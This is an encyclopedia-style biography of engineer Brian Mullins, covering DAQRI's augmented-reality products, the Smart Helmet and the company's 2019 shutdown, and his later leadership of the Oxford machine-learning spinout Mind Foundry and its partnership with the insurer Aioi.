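# Brian Mullins: from DAQRI's augmented reality to Mind Foundry

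## Early career and the founding of DAQRI, to 2013

Brian Mullins is an American engineer and entrepreneur, known mainly for DAQRI, a Los Angeles company that made augmented-reality products. Augmented reality lays digital images or data over the user's view of the real world, through a phone or a worn display. Mullins trained at the US Merchant Marine Academy, worked on ship simulators for the Department of Transportation and consulted for the US Navy. He then moved into factory robotics, and in 2010 he co-founded DAQRI. He ran the company until October 2017, when, according to Business Insider's *The startup that built an augmented reality headset into a helmet*, its chief product officer, Roy Ashok, replaced him and Mullins kept a seat on the board. He then led Mind Foundry, a machine-learning company that grew out of the University of Oxford, and left it in 2025.

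### Ships, the Navy and factory robots

The Merchant Marine Academy in Kings Point, New York, trains officers for commercial shipping. Mullins earned a Bachelor of Science there and studied electrical and mechanical engineering, according to the biographical note in Fortune's *DAQRI CEO Brian Mullins* (2013). At a Senate committee hearing on AR in November 2016, Senator Roger Wicker, who sat on the Academy's board, asked him about his engineering studies and his semester at sea. Mullins called the sea term one of the best experiences of his life and admitted, to laughter, that he had not yet joined the alumni association, according to the official record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Exploring Augmented Reality* (2017).

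In his written statement for that hearing, *Testimony of Brian Mullins, CEO of DAQRI*, Mullins (2016) dated his first work with AR to 1997, when he joined the Department of Transportation after graduating. He worked at the department's Computer-Aided Operational Research Facility, where he supported simulation and network technologies. The Next Web's *DAQRI and the playful future of augmented reality* (2013) has the most concrete account of the job. His team built a huge virtual shipyard for docking practice and hacked pairs of binoculars to work as mixed-reality displays, which combined simulated images with real ones.

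He then spent three years in San Diego consulting for the Space and Naval Warfare Systems Command on military command and control systems, before moving into industrial robotics. Mullins told the senators that on the factory floor he saw how much automation could raise efficiency, and was dismayed at how it left workers behind. He came to believe that AR could help people keep pace with the machines. DAQRI was his third company. He told the lawyer's blog Augmented Legality (*Brian Mullins of daqri*, 2011) that his second company was in manufacturing, but he named neither of the first two.

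These accounts agree on the employers and their order, but nearly all of them trace back to Mullins. The Journal (2014), an Irish news site, described the two government jobs in almost the same words Fortune used four months earlier, so both probably drew on one company biography. Wicker's questions are closer to independent confirmation, but they cover only the Academy.

### Founding, and who the founders were

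Apple released the iPhone 4 in June 2010. Mullins told The Journal that he "dropped everything and started DAQRI", because a phone could now do what had taken a supercomputer when he worked on simulation in the late 1990s. The phone had enough computing power and, just as important, a decent camera. Buntz (2016) tells the same story in *Smart Helmet Firm Plots Industrial Internet Blockbuster* and explains that the name, which sounds like "daiquiri", refers to the mixing of real and virtual. The new company worked out of public view for about a year and wrote its image-recognition algorithms from scratch.

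Accounts differ on whether Mullins founded DAQRI alone. In his written testimony for the 2016 Senate hearing, he called himself "the founder and CEO". The Next Web's *DAQRI raises $15M to develop its augmented reality platform* (2013) gave him the same title, as did Business Insider in 2017, and Buntz mentions no partner. But Augmented Legality had introduced him as "co-founder and CEO" in June 2011, and Senator John Thune, who chaired the 2016 hearing, also presented him as co-founder.

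Silicon Republic, an Irish technology site, called Gaia Dempsey a DAQRI co-founder when reporting a 2015 conference talk. *Brian Mullins*, an early, undated IdeaMensch interview, credits Dempsey with arranging the piece but gives her title as co-founder of a different firm, Demeter Interactive. She may have helped found both. Online reference entries add a third founder, Philip Tolk, but Mullins did not mention him in his testimony or in his interviews with Augmented Legality and The Journal. "Co-founder" is the safer description of Mullins, mainly because it dates from the company's first months in public. None of these accounts explains how the founders divided the work or the shares.

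### How the first product worked

DAQRI's first product was a publishing platform built around QR codes. The company showed it at the Launch conference in February 2011. Anyone who pointed an iPhone running the DAQRI app at a suitable code saw a three-dimensional image, sometimes a moving one, floating over the code on the screen.

To make that image appear, software searches each picture from the phone's camera for a recognisable pattern, called a marker. A QR code's black and white cells carry the address of the content the app should fetch, and its square outline serves as a reference for position. Seen from an angle, the flat square appears in the picture as a lopsided four-sided figure, whose exact shape depends on where the phone is. Each of the four corners has a horizontal and a vertical position in the picture, which gives eight measurements. These are enough to work out the six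 unknowns in the phone's placement relative to the code, three for its position and three for the direction in which it points.

The app then draws the model as it would appear from that position. As in any simple camera, a point's distance from the centre of the picture equals the focal length times the point's sideways offset, divided by its distance from the lens. If a phone with a focal length of 1,000 pixels is held 40 centimetres directly above a code, a point on the paper 2 centimetres to the right of the centre appears 50 pixels to the right of centre on the screen. A point on the model with the same offset, but 10 centimetres above the paper, is only 30 centimetres from the lens and appears 67 pixels to the right. These differences make the model seem to stand up off the page. The app repeats the calculation for every new picture, so the model stays in place as the phone moves.

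The publisher of the content chose where the model appeared. *Optimize your QR code differently with Daqri* (Verhaeghe, 2011) describes the private test version, in which the AR tab had boxes for x, y and z coordinates and a rotation control, all relative to the QR code. Publishers didn't need to write a program, though DAQRI planned to let advanced users add interactive behaviour in the scripting languages Lua and Python. The same QR code could also lead to an ordinary mobile page of picture links, which the publisher could limit to certain places and times.

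Mullins chose QR codes because people already knew what to do with them, and because companies were already paying for the space on their packaging. Most AR markers of the time used thick black lines, which cameras pick out easily. QR codes have finer detail, and he told Augmented Legality that it "took a lot of refinement" before the software could handle them. He saw the code as a stopgap, and expected that within a year or two the app would use it to find the flat surface and then follow natural features around it, until no marker was necessary.

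The bakery company Goldilocks was an early customer of the platform. For Mother's Day 2011 it sold cakes topped with a chocolate QR code, and a mother who scanned the code with an iPhone or iPad could watch an animation of teddy bears or opening flowers. Techli's *Daqri* reported that the bakery's sales rose 40 percent over the previous Mother's Day. It is unclear how much of the rise the animation caused, since the figure comes with no comparison to shops that sold plain cakes.

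*Daqri connects QR codes to augmented reality* (2011) called the launch demonstration one of the "whizziest" at the conference, but raised the concern that DAQRI would become another CueCat, a barcode scanner meant for home use that consumers mostly ignored. The objection was that even if the technology worked perfectly, people might not bother to get out a phone and scan something.

### From the "YouTube" to the "Adobe" of augmented reality

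In 2011 Mullins repeatedly compared DAQRI to YouTube. He argued that hardly any websites had video before YouTube, and that afterwards anyone could publish it without writing code. He wanted DAQRI to do the same for AR. By July 2013 he had changed the plan, telling The Next Web that the market was still unfamiliar with the technology. A site for sharing AR needs many people who already make it. DAQRI turned to selling design tools to professionals instead and compared itself to Adobe, the maker of Photoshop.

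Much of DAQRI's paid work was advertising. A 2011 partnership with the printing company Quad/Graphics gave it access to clients such as Target, Lego and the magazine *Maxim*, and DAQRI also made promotional pieces for 20th Century Fox and Sony. In one magazine advertisement for a Batman costume, a swarm of bats flew out over a backdrop of Gotham City. Two articles in The Next Web that summer put the output at more than 1,000 AR campaigns or "experiences", but one attributed the number to the Quad/Graphics partnership and the other to a version of the software that clients released under their own names.

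By then the company was calling its work "4D". DAQRI's *Elements 4D Chemistry Lesson Plan* (2014) defines this as AR combined with other technologies into "a new communication medium" that fits images and information into the user's surroundings in real time and lets the user manipulate them. Mullins told The Next Web that film-makers build tension by deciding where the camera looks, which does not work in 4D because "the user controls the point of view". In January 2014 Kaufman (2014), in *Augmented Reality Needs Powerful Storytelling and Interaction*, quoted him as saying that DAQRI also used context to decide what to display and how. The term "4D" has little to do with a mathematical fourth dimension and was partly branding. AR models that a viewer could walk around were not new in 2013, and DAQRI's own chocolate-coded cakes had offered one two years earlier.

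The clearest examples are the education products, such as Elements 4D, a set of six blocks with a chemical element on each face, 36 in all. A student pointed a phone or tablet at a block to see the element, then pushed two blocks together. If the two elements react, the app showed the reaction, the resulting compound and the chemical equation. Calcium and oxygen, for instance, produced calcium oxide, or lime, shown as a white powder. The lesson plan had students use the periodic table to predict which pairs would react, then test their predictions with the blocks.

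DAQRI raised money for wooden versions of the blocks on Kickstarter in July 2013. Mobile Marketing Magazine's *DAQRI Kicks Off Crowdfunding for AR Project* saw the campaign as a test of whether people would pay for AR, since most of it had been free advertising until then and a set of blocks cost a backer at least $25. The campaign met its goal, according to *Elements 4D by DAQRI*, an entry in edshelf's directory of classroom software. A companion app, Anatomy 4D, turned a printed poster into a model of the body's systems. By that July it had been downloaded more than 300,000 times, and the average session lasted eight minutes.

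Phones still limited augmented reality. A typical AR file was about one megabyte in DAQRI's first year, but by mid-2013 some publishers were distributing files of 45 to 50 megabytes, and users had to wait for them to download. The Next Web liked the products but found the graphics rudimentary and thought that looking through a screen made it hard to suspend disbelief.

### The 2013 funding round

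On 4 June 2013 DAQRI announced $15 million from investors led by Tarsadia Investments. The company planned to hire engineers and designers and build up a sales team to find clients in the United States and abroad. Xconomy's *Daqri Obtains $15,000,000 Series A Funding Round* (2013) lists the deal as a Series A, the usual name for a start-up's first large investment round, and names no investor besides Tarsadia.

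Troy Carter, the music manager who ran Atom Factory, joined the advisory board at the same time. The actor Ashton Kutcher and the musician D.A. Wallach also became advisers, and Disruption's *Brian Mullins*, a later magazine profile, describes Wallach as an investor too. Mullins said that Carter's arrival would probably bring more marketing and entertainment campaigns. By April 2014, however, industry had become DAQRI's largest and fastest-growing sector, according to The Journal, and that year the company began work on the Smart Helmet, a hard hat with a see-through display.

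### What Mullins expected of augmented reality

In June 2011 Mullins predicted that AR eyewear affordable and comfortable enough to wear all day would be on sale within two years. Two years later the closest device was Google Glass, which was still a prototype, and its small screen was in the wrong place to overlay images on what the wearer was looking at. In April 2014 he told The Journal that in five years "you wouldn't be able to imagine a world without" AR.

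In an interview Fortune published on 10 December 2013, between those two forecasts, he gave no date and named no particular product. Asked which technology sector excited him most, he answered 4D, because it could change "so many industries" and have a profound effect on humanity. He also mentioned wearable devices, medical technology and "math-based currencies". His oddest remark, which he did not explain, was that 3D printing and 4D were "one and the same" from the standpoint of information theory. Presumably he meant that both start from a digital model and put it into physical space, the printer as an object and AR as an image.

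## The Smart Helmet and the closure of DAQRI, 2014 to 2019

DAQRI unveiled the Smart Helmet in September 2014. The company's Kickstarter campaign for the chemistry blocks had drawn fewer than 200 backers, according to a 2020 account of DAQRI's collapse by the technology news site Protocol, which interviewed more than ten former employees. Executives concluded that they were far too early for consumer AR and decided to sell to businesses instead.

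DAQRI also decided to build its own hardware. Regan Wynne, its marketing director, told Buntz that no one else was making what the company wanted. In *Q+A*, an interview with the building-design magazine Architect, Mullins argued that a consumer headset would not meet the needs of an industrial site, and that it was easier to combine a display with protective equipment by designing both from the start. DAQRI was betting that employers would pay a high price for a device that earned its cost back.

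Tarsadia Investments, which had led the 2013 funding round, funded the effort. Former employees told Protocol that Tarsadia bought the company outright instead of taking the usual minority stake. A co-founder, whom Protocol did not name, sued, alleging that he had lost his fair share. His lawsuit revealed that an asset transfer in May 2013 valued DAQRI at only $5 million.

### How the helmet worked

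DAQRI's phone app had needed a printed code to work out where the phone was. The helmet had to work without one, because putting codes on every pipe in a refinery would be impractical. It used visual-inertial navigation, which combines cameras with motion sensors. Software finds corners and edges in the camera images and tracks how they shift from one image to the next. Between images, the motion sensors measure how the head accelerates and turns.

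Neither the camera nor the motion sensors are good enough alone. Pictures blur when the head turns quickly, and errors from the motion sensors build up. The software adds up acceleration twice to get a position, so a constant error of *a* in the acceleration becomes a position error of ½*at*² after *t* seconds. If a sensor reads 0.01 metres per second squared too high, the calculated position is off by half a metre after ten seconds, enough to put a label on the wrong valve. The software can correct this drift using fixed landmarks in the camera pictures.

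*Engineering Safety with Smart Helmets*, an article from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, describes the helmet's thermal camera, which showed the temperature of objects so that the wearer could avoid touching a hot pipe. Depth cameras faced forwards and backwards and could set off an alarm if, for example, a forklift reversed towards the wearer. An Intel Core m7 processor combined the readings, and a see-through display in the visor laid the results over the wearer's view. An optional headband tracked heart rate, skin temperature, blood oxygen and brain activity. Customers could build their own work instructions by dragging and dropping models in DAQRI's 4D Studio software.

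Mullins told ASME that the helmet's weight was within the normal range for hard hats. VR & AR Wiki's *DAQRI Smart Helmet* lists it as 3.3 pounds, several times the weight of an ordinary hard hat. The wiki is a weak source because it marks some values as estimates and lists Windows as the operating system, while a former employee told Protocol that DAQRI used Android and then Linux. Even so, the computer, battery and several cameras inside the helmet almost certainly made it heavier than an empty hard hat.

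The $15,000 price usually reported for the Smart Helmet covered more than the helmet itself. In November 2016, it was the fee for joining an early-adopter programme that included a helmet, and Wynne told Buntz that the helmet had no separate price. By October 2017, Business Insider gave $15,000 as the retail price, including customer service.

### Trials in steel, gas and construction

One of the first pilots was at the KSP Steel plant in Kazakhstan. The plant was too loud for walkie-talkies, so whenever an operation stopped or started, the operator walked back to the control room to look up data. With the helmet, the operator could see the same data on the factory floor.

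Mullins estimated that without these trips the plant could raise productivity by about 40 percent and cut downtime by half. These were projections, and ASME reports no measured output from the trial. If output rises in proportion to running time, halving the downtime would raise output by 40 percent only if the plant had been idle 44 percent of the time. Its running time would then rise from 56 to 78 percent. Productivity can also rise in other ways, for instance if fewer people do the same work, but ASME does not explain how Mullins reached either number.

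The evidence from Siemens is better because it comes from the customer. VRROOM's *Siemens Expands Testing Of AR Helmet* reproduces a *Wall Street Journal* report from July 2017 on a test that began in Berlin the previous summer. Four engineers wore the helmet to assemble parts of a 1,000-pound burner for a gas turbine, following step-by-step instructions and 3D images. One of them, who had never assembled a burner, reported finishing in 45 minutes. Frank Vossnacker, the Siemens manager in charge, said a first-timer would otherwise need about a day, after classroom training. Comparing one engineer's own timing with a manager's estimate is a poor guide to the average saving, though chance alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

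Vossnacker cared more about the helmet's toughness, since few devices could stand the dust and heat his service crews worked in. He also liked a simple feature for recording serial numbers. Workers had previously written the numbers on paper and sometimes got them wrong. With the helmet, a worker read the number aloud, the helmet played it back as a check, and the software stored it. Siemens planned to offer the helmet to dozens more engineers in 2017 for turbine shutdowns, which can occupy hundreds of workers for up to a month.

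General Electric tried the helmet at a gas plant in Qatar, where field engineers could use it to contact colleagues at headquarters, according to *Move Over Pokémon, GE Is Testing Augmented Reality Helmets* (Pomerantz, 2016), an article on the company's own news site. eeNews Europe reported that, in a hospital project for the builder Mortenson, DAQRI laid the design drawings over blank walls to show where each fitting would go. Neither account gives a measured saving.

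### Four acquisitions and $275 million

DAQRI bought much of the expertise it needed. In 2015 it acquired Melon, which made a headband that read brain activity, and ARToolworks, whose open-source ARToolKit was one of the earliest software libraries for AR. In March 2016 it added 1066 Labs, a manufacturer of head-mounted displays, and Two Trees Photonics, a British developer of holographic displays for car windscreens. The helmet's optional headband probably drew on Melon's work, and buying 1066 Labs brought production in-house, according to the VR & AR Wiki entry on DAQRI. The company grew to around 400 employees, with six offices in California, Ireland, Britain and Austria.

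Two reports of DAQRI's total funding, published within six months of each other, differ by a factor of two. In February 2017, Business Insider's *A virtual reality company that raised $132 million is laying off staff* cited the $132 million total from PitchBook, a database of private investments, and added that DAQRI had been seeking another $200 million but had not yet closed the deal. By the end of July, the *Wall Street Journal* put the total at $275 million. Road to VR's *Well-funded AR Headset Startup DAQRI is Shutting Down* reports a $260 million investment in 2017, which appears to explain the increase, but adding that to PitchBook's figure would give $392 million, not $275 million.

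The figures are consistent if the $260 million was everything DAQRI received after its $15 million round in 2013. Protocol describes a steady flow of cash from Tarsadia rather than one huge round, and a private owner doesn't have to announce each payment. PitchBook had probably missed some payments, though part of the $143 million difference may have been new money that arrived between February and July. Protocol's sources put the final total at around $300 million.

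### What Mullins told the Senate

The hearing on 16 November 2016 was the first in Congress on augmented reality, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce to Convene First Congressional Hearing on Augmented Reality* (2016). DAQRI had demonstrated the helmet and a car display to senators earlier that day. Mullins argued that technology usually creates better jobs than it destroys, but that the change can take years and leave a whole group of workers stranded. He said AR would help them by shortening the time needed to learn a new trade.

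Mullins's main evidence was a study by Boeing and Iowa State University, in which trainees assembled an aircraft wingtip. In his written account, first-time trainees with AR instructions made one-sixteenth as many errors as those with instructions on a desktop computer, and took 30 percent less time on average. On the second attempt, the AR group made no errors. He also cited a 94 percent improvement in first-time quality, which appears to be the same result, since one-sixteenth as many errors is a reduction of 94 percent. When he spoke, he extended the comparison from desktop instructions to "any other training method". He did not say that the trainees wore DAQRI's helmet, so the study is better evidence for AR instructions in general than for his product.

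Senator Wicker asked whether the helmet would create jobs or replace them. Mullins answered that the company had designed it to create jobs, and that customers were already training welders faster than trade schools could. In written replies published by the Senate Commerce Committee, he gave the example of a laid-off coal miner who could retrain without two or four years of college. He also cited the Yale economist William Nordhaus, who found that rapid productivity growth in manufacturing had raised employment there. That finding concerns manufacturing as a whole. Mullins did not address the possibility that an employer whose novices can do skilled work after an hour with a headset might need fewer skilled workers, or pay them less.

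Senator Bill Nelson asked if a hacker could make a pilot see a flock of birds that was not there. Mullins said yes. As the technology improved, he said, virtual objects could become indistinguishable from real ones, and the industry had to plan for security early. On regulation, he asked the committee to treat consumer and industrial uses separately. He also said that DAQRI's technology was already in hundreds of thousands of cars. That technology presumably came with Two Trees, which DAQRI had owned for only eight months.

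### Patents and awards

Mullins's company biography lists the Senate testimony, over 100 US patents, an Edison award and a place on CNBC's Disruptor 50. The official record confirms the testimony. CNBC put DAQRI on its 2016 list, which ranks companies rather than their chief executives. The Edison award is unconfirmed, and the 2016 articles on the helmet by Buntz and Architect do not mention it.

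The patent count is probably too high if it means patents granted in the United States. Patent Leaderboard, a site that ranks inventors, lists 120 under the name Brian Mullins, but it has merged several people with that name. Twelve of the patents belong to the medical device maker Medtronic and seven to the computer-security firm RSA. About 88 belong to DAQRI or to firms that appear to have taken over its inventions. Including pending applications or foreign patents could bring the total above 100.

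### The helmet falters and Mullins leaves

By 2016 the helmet had problems. Former employees told Protocol that DAQRI switched the operating system from Android to Linux shortly before the planned release and struggled to get the safety certificates that industrial sites require. Just before the March 2016 launch, Mullins told Architect that certification was still under way. The features that impressed buyers also put off some of the workers who had to wear the helmet. A thermal camera was useful in a sales pitch, but workers often cared more about simple things, such as being able to see behind them.

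In the Siemens test, engineers at a customer's site used the helmet to assemble real parts, so one employee of about four years overstated the case in telling Protocol that "None of it was real." A former senior employee's statement that DAQRI never finished the product for large-scale use fits both accounts better. All of Protocol's sources were anonymous and some had lost their jobs, but several praised the company and its leaders. Mullins, Ashok and Tarsadia did not answer Protocol's requests for comment.

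In February 2017 DAQRI cut about a quarter of its staff. VRROOM's *AR Helmet Maker Daqri Cuts 25% Staff Worldwide*, a copy of Business Insider's report, gives a workforce of nearly 400, which would mean about 100 job losses. Display Daily, a trade publication, reported around 80 job losses out of 330 staff, and Protocol also gives 80. DAQRI described the cuts as a "small fraction" and said it was hiring for more than two dozen posts. Around the same time, it hired about 15 engineers and scientists, led by Xbox co-creator Seamus Blackley, to work on a new way of shaping light with software.

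Mullins was still talking about expansion that summer. In an interview reproduced in VRROOM's *Why Daqri Has Spread Its Bets With AR Tech*, he said the industry had proved that AR helped workers and now had to work out how customers would buy thousands of units. He compared AR headsets to the first iPhone, which was crude but good enough to start an industry. He expected consumers to wait perhaps ten years for a device good enough to take to work as well.

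On 10 October 2017 DAQRI announced that Roy Ashok, its chief product officer and a former Qualcomm director, would replace Mullins. The company presented this as an orderly handover in which Mullins would become an adviser and stay on the board, and he called Ashok the "absolute right choice". Protocol wrote that Mullins was forced out, and Next Reality's *Daqri's Patent Portfolio & Trademarks Put Up for Sale* (2020) attributed the change to the board. Companies often give a departing founder a board seat and a kind statement, so these do not show that he wanted to leave. Given the layoffs and the stalled helmet, the board probably made the decision.

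### The Smart Glasses and the shutdown

DAQRI introduced its Smart Glasses in January 2017, while Mullins was in charge, and began shipping them in November, a month after he stepped down. They cost $4,995 and weighed about 14 ounces, with the computer in a separate pack worn on the body. By the end of the year Ashok had said the helmet was no longer a focus. In March 2018 the company launched Worksense, a set of applications for the glasses that offered guided instructions and help from remote experts.

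By mid-2019 DAQRI had sold and deployed just 700 units, according to the sale agent's figures reported by Next Reality. It had about 120 customers, with an average of about six units each. Even if every unit had been a $15,000 helmet, sales would have totalled $10.5 million, less than 4 percent of the $275 million invested. Licence fees for car displays would have added some revenue, but Tarsadia moved that business into a separate company, Envisics, in 2018. Blackley's team became another company, Pacific Light & Hologram.

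In September 2019 DAQRI told customers by email that it would retire the glasses and Worksense at the end of the month, sell assets, and wind down. It closed its Los Angeles headquarters and laid off its last employees.

### Why it failed

Price and weight were obstacles, but DAQRI's glasses were lighter than the helmet and cost two-thirds less, and the company still sold few. Microsoft was a serious competitor. Its HoloLens headset went on sale for $3,000 in 2016, and by the time DAQRI's glasses shipped, the commercial version of HoloLens cost about the same as they did. Brian Blau, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told the 2016 Senate hearing that AR headset sales that year would reach several hundred thousand. Even if the true number was a tenth of that, DAQRI sold only a small share of the headsets companies were buying, so a lack of demand does not fully explain its low sales.

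The AR company Meta, which was unrelated to Facebook, charged far less than DAQRI but failed in the same year. Its second headset sold for $949, although it had to be plugged into a computer. In September 2018, Meta put two-thirds of its roughly 100 employees on leave after failing to raise more money, and it was insolvent by January 2019. Engadget's *Another AR headset startup closes its doors* (2019) puts Meta's funding at $73 million and notes that investors had become wary of AR headsets because they were so hard to make. Neither company could survive on its sales when investors stopped funding it, whereas Microsoft could keep going through years of weak sales because it had other businesses.

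Tarsadia was patient and supplied most of DAQRI's funding, which was nearly four times Meta's. Its money may have done harm. Former employees blamed lavish spending and projects that dragged on too long, and said that managers avoided discussing problems frankly because Tarsadia executives attended their planning retreats. Much of this happened under Mullins, who led the company as it moved into hardware, made four acquisitions and grew to 400 people. Ashok had nearly two years to sell a cheaper, lighter product and also failed. The most likely cause is that companies willingly paid for trials but rarely went on to equip a workforce, and DAQRI had built itself to handle the thousands of orders it expected after the trials.

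### What became of the technology

Snap, the maker of Snapchat, took on about two dozen DAQRI employees and some of the company's assets in late 2019. The employees moved into a new office in Vienna under Daniel Wagner, DAQRI's former chief technology officer. Snap did not disclose the price, but its annual report lists a $34 million acquisition around that time.

In February 2020 Hilco Streambank (2020), a firm that sells intellectual property, offered DAQRI's patents separately for sale or licence. The portfolio held 127 granted US and foreign patents and 52 applications, covering displays, eye tracking, computer vision and other technologies. Hilco Streambank approached over 100 possible buyers, seven of whom expressed interest, and closed a sale in June 2020 on undisclosed terms.

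Virtual Reality Times' *Facebook Purchased Daqri Patents* reported that Facebook acquired more than 100 of DAQRI's patents and applications through an intermediary in the summer of 2021. The article described the purchase as defensive, meant to keep the patents away from anyone who might sue over Facebook's own AR products. The patent directory TREA lists inventions by Mullins under both Facebook's successor, Meta Platforms, and RPX, a company that buys patents to protect its clients from lawsuits and may have been the intermediary. One of these inventions, a "directional augmented reality system", received a US patent in January 2025, more than five years after DAQRI closed.

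## Mullins joins Mind Foundry and an insurer funds its growth, 2016 to 2023

Mullins joined the board of Mind Foundry on 17 June 2019, three months before DAQRI closed. Mind Foundry made machine learning software, which finds patterns in past data and uses them to make predictions about new cases. Two Oxford professors, Stephen Roberts and Maike Osborne, had founded the company to sell methods from the university's Machine Learning Research Group. Osborne was already known for a 2013 study with the economist Carl Benedikt Frey on which jobs were easiest to automate.

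Some accounts date the company to 2015 and others to 2016. Roberts and Osborne became directors in December 2015, according to Companies House, the British company register, and the university announced the spinout in February 2016. Oxford University Innovation's *Machine learning spinout from Oxford University unlocks big data insights* (2016) reports £1.2 million in seed funding from private investors, a university fund and the investment company Oxford Sciences Innovation. It also lists BAE Systems and Rolls-Royce as users of the founders' techniques. The company was only a few months old, so they had probably been clients of the research group, which did commercial consulting.

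### Bayesian machine learning

Bayesian methods are "at the heart of many" of Mind Foundry's products, according to the company's *All You Need to Know about the Aioi R&D Lab*. These methods represent what is known as probabilities and update them as data arrive, so each prediction includes a measure of its uncertainty.

Suppose an insurer wants to warn drivers who brake harshly on more than 25 percent of their trips. A new customer has braked harshly on 1 of 8 recorded trips, and a long-standing customer on 199 of 998. Before it has any data, the model treats every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. After *k* harsh trips out of *n*, its estimate of the rate is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). That gives 2/10 for the new customer and 200/1,000 for the long-standing one, or 20 percent for both.

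A program that reported only its best guess would treat the two drivers alike. But there is about a 30 percent chance that the new customer's true rate is above 25 percent, compared with less than 0.1 percent for the long-standing customer. The insurer can safely leave the long-standing customer alone, but should collect more trips from the new one before deciding.

In an interview for Kahn's *Why generative A.I. isn't ready for 'high stakes'* (2023), Roberts called such methods "humble and honest" because they can warn a user when a prediction is less reliable. The warning still depends on the model's assumptions. If the long-standing customer's eyesight fails and the designers didn't allow for drivers to change, the 998 old trips will keep the estimate too low, and the model will greatly understate the uncertainty.

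### How Mullins became chief executive

Mind Foundry had already changed leaders at least once. Its first chief executive was David Pool, who came from two data-analysis companies. The company register lists "chief executive" as the occupation of John Clarke, a director from May 2017 to October 2018, and of Paul Reader, who joined the board in December 2018. If Clarke and Reader both ran Mind Foundry, Mullins was its fourth chief executive in less than four years.

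The date when Mullins succeeded Reader as chief executive is not public. The launch announcement of 19 June, Mind Foundry (2019), named Reader as the leader of the launch of the company's main product and did not mention Mullins, who became a director five days after the launch. Raconteur's *Launching a new era of augmented AI*, written about seven months after Reader's appointment, still presented Reader as the company's spokesman. Mind Foundry's *Leadership Team* page listed Mullins as chief executive from 2019, so he probably took over in the second half of that year. Reader stayed on the board until 5 June 2020.

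Only Mullins has described how the company recruited him. He told Entrepreneur UK's *Fire, Failure, and Funding* (2025) that the founders "reached out to me to lead the company". In *What's Beautiful About AI?*, a Beauty at Work podcast, he said he had heard that the two professors were looking for someone to expand the business, and that it took him "about 30 seconds" to want the job. The two accounts are compatible if an investor or recruiter told him about the vacancy before the founders contacted him, but he mentioned no such person.

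### From "citizen data scientists" to high stakes

In June 2019, Mind Foundry launched a cloud service for people who understood a business problem but had no training in data science. Users supplied their firm's existing data and followed simple steps. The software then built a predictive model in minutes or hours and recorded how it did so. Reader argued that experts had designed most rival products for other experts. The company wanted to create 1,000 "citizen data scientists" by 2020, but did not mention this target when it announced its funding in November 2019.

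Raconteur's article called Mind Foundry the "world leader" in its field, and the same sentence also appears there as a quotation from Reader. The claim is better read as publicity than as reporting, especially since the company had only just found its first subscribers.

By October 2022, Mullins's team was building AI for "high stake applications" in insurance, government, security and defence, according to a University of Oxford (2022) seminar notice. Errors in such applications seriously affect individuals or whole populations. Mullins told Beauty at Work that the professors had spun the company out for this purpose. But the 2016 announcement had suggested high-frequency trading, business recommendations and warnings of machinery faults as uses. The narrower focus came later, most likely under Mullins, who had made a similar change at DAQRI in 2013, when he gave up on a service for everyone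 and sold tools to professionals instead.

The change made commercial sense because an insurer has to show regulators why its model sets a higher price for one customer than another. This gives it much more reason to pay for methods that people can inspect than a firm has when it predicts which customers will open an email.

### Aioi's investment and the joint laboratory

Aioi Nissay Dowa, part of Japan's MS&AD Insurance Group, was the insurer that mattered most to Mind Foundry. In 2015 it bought the owner of Insure the Box, a British seller of telematics insurance, which uses data recorded in the car to set prices. The purchase gave Aioi a large store of British driving and crash records. This led Aioi to Oxford, according to Naoko Kishi (2025) in *社会的課題に向けたビジネスソリューションの構築*, a Yokohama National University case study. Aioi had many possible uses for data, from catching false claims to finding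 bridges in need of repair, and managing a different partner for each would have cost too much. It wanted a university with a wide range of specialists, and its talks with Oxford led it to Mind Foundry.

Aioi Nissay Dowa Insurance agreed to invest about 1 billion yen (roughly $9.6 million at the time) after a trial on Insure the Box data, according to its *英国オックスフォード大学スピンアウト企業 Mind Foundry 社との資本業務提携について* (2020). On 9 November Mind Foundry (2020) announced a Series A round of $13.6 million. If Aioi's whole investment went into that round, it supplied about 70 percent of the money. The other investors were the university, Oxford Sciences Innovation, the fund manager Parkwalk Advisors and a smaller Oxford technology fund.

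The company said it had raised $24.4 million in total by then, so it had raised $10.8 million before the Series A. The seed round raised only about $1.7 million, so the other $9 million or so must have come between 2016 and 2020. Some of it probably came from Parkwalk, which took a board seat in March 2019. Mullins left this money out when he summarised the company's funding for Entrepreneur UK.

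In October 2023 Mind Foundry raised another $22 million from Aioi, Parkwalk and the university. Carrier Management (2023), an insurance trade publication, gave the new total as $44 million, as did Mullins. Adding $22 million to the earlier $24.4 million gives $46.4 million, but exchange rates probably explain the difference. Penningtons Manches Cooper, the company's law firm, put the 2020 total at more than £18 million in *Corporate team advises AI spin out on Series A investment*. By October 2023 the pound had fallen, and £18 million was worth about $22 million.

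Between the two rounds, in November 2022, Aioi and Mind Foundry founded a joint research laboratory, the Aioi R&D Lab – Oxford. They announced it on 21 February 2023, when Aioi and its European subsidiary also said they were making "a significant investment" in Mind Foundry. They did not disclose the amount, but it was most likely part of the $22 million, since another large payment would have pushed the total above $44 million.

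People from Aioi held most of the senior posts at the laboratory. Jimenez-Sanchez (2023) reported in *Aioi Nissay Dowa Europe partners with AI company Mind Foundry* that Michael Kainzbauer, who ran Aioi's European subsidiary, chaired the board and that Jun Ikegami, also from Aioi, became chief executive. Mullins sat on the board. Seven Oxford professors, including Roberts and Osborne, formed an advisory board.

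Mind Foundry's *First-of-its-kind lab launches to build AI-powered future of insurance* (2023) lists the research topics, which included a policy that would cover a person rather than a car, following a commuter from a shared car to a train and then a rented scooter. Another topic was insurance for self-driving cars. Kainzbauer told Kahn that insurers would have to shift their main focus from the driver's liability to the car and its software, probably across a whole fleet.

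By then Aioi was Mind Foundry's investor, customer, research partner and source of data. Mullins later advised founders to avoid investors for whom the sum invested is significant, because they worry too much. The investment was a small sum for Aioi, which also had crash records that an AI start-up could hardly have bought. But Mind Foundry came to depend heavily on Aioi. In November 2025, after Mullins had left, the laboratory agreed to take over Mind Foundry's AI consulting business, according to Aioi Nissay Dowa Insurance's *英国パートナー会社 Mind Foundry 社の AI 開発コンサルティング事業を譲り受け* (2025).

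### Scores, undeclared deliveries and the costliest claims

The simplest insurance product was a score in a phone app that showed customers how safely they drove. Kainzbauer said seeing the score often made people drive more carefully, but he gave no figures. Another model was used to find drivers who delivered goods in cars insured only for private use. In its first 30 days it found more than 40,000 such trips and 100 policyholders making deliveries. Underwriters then reviewed each case.

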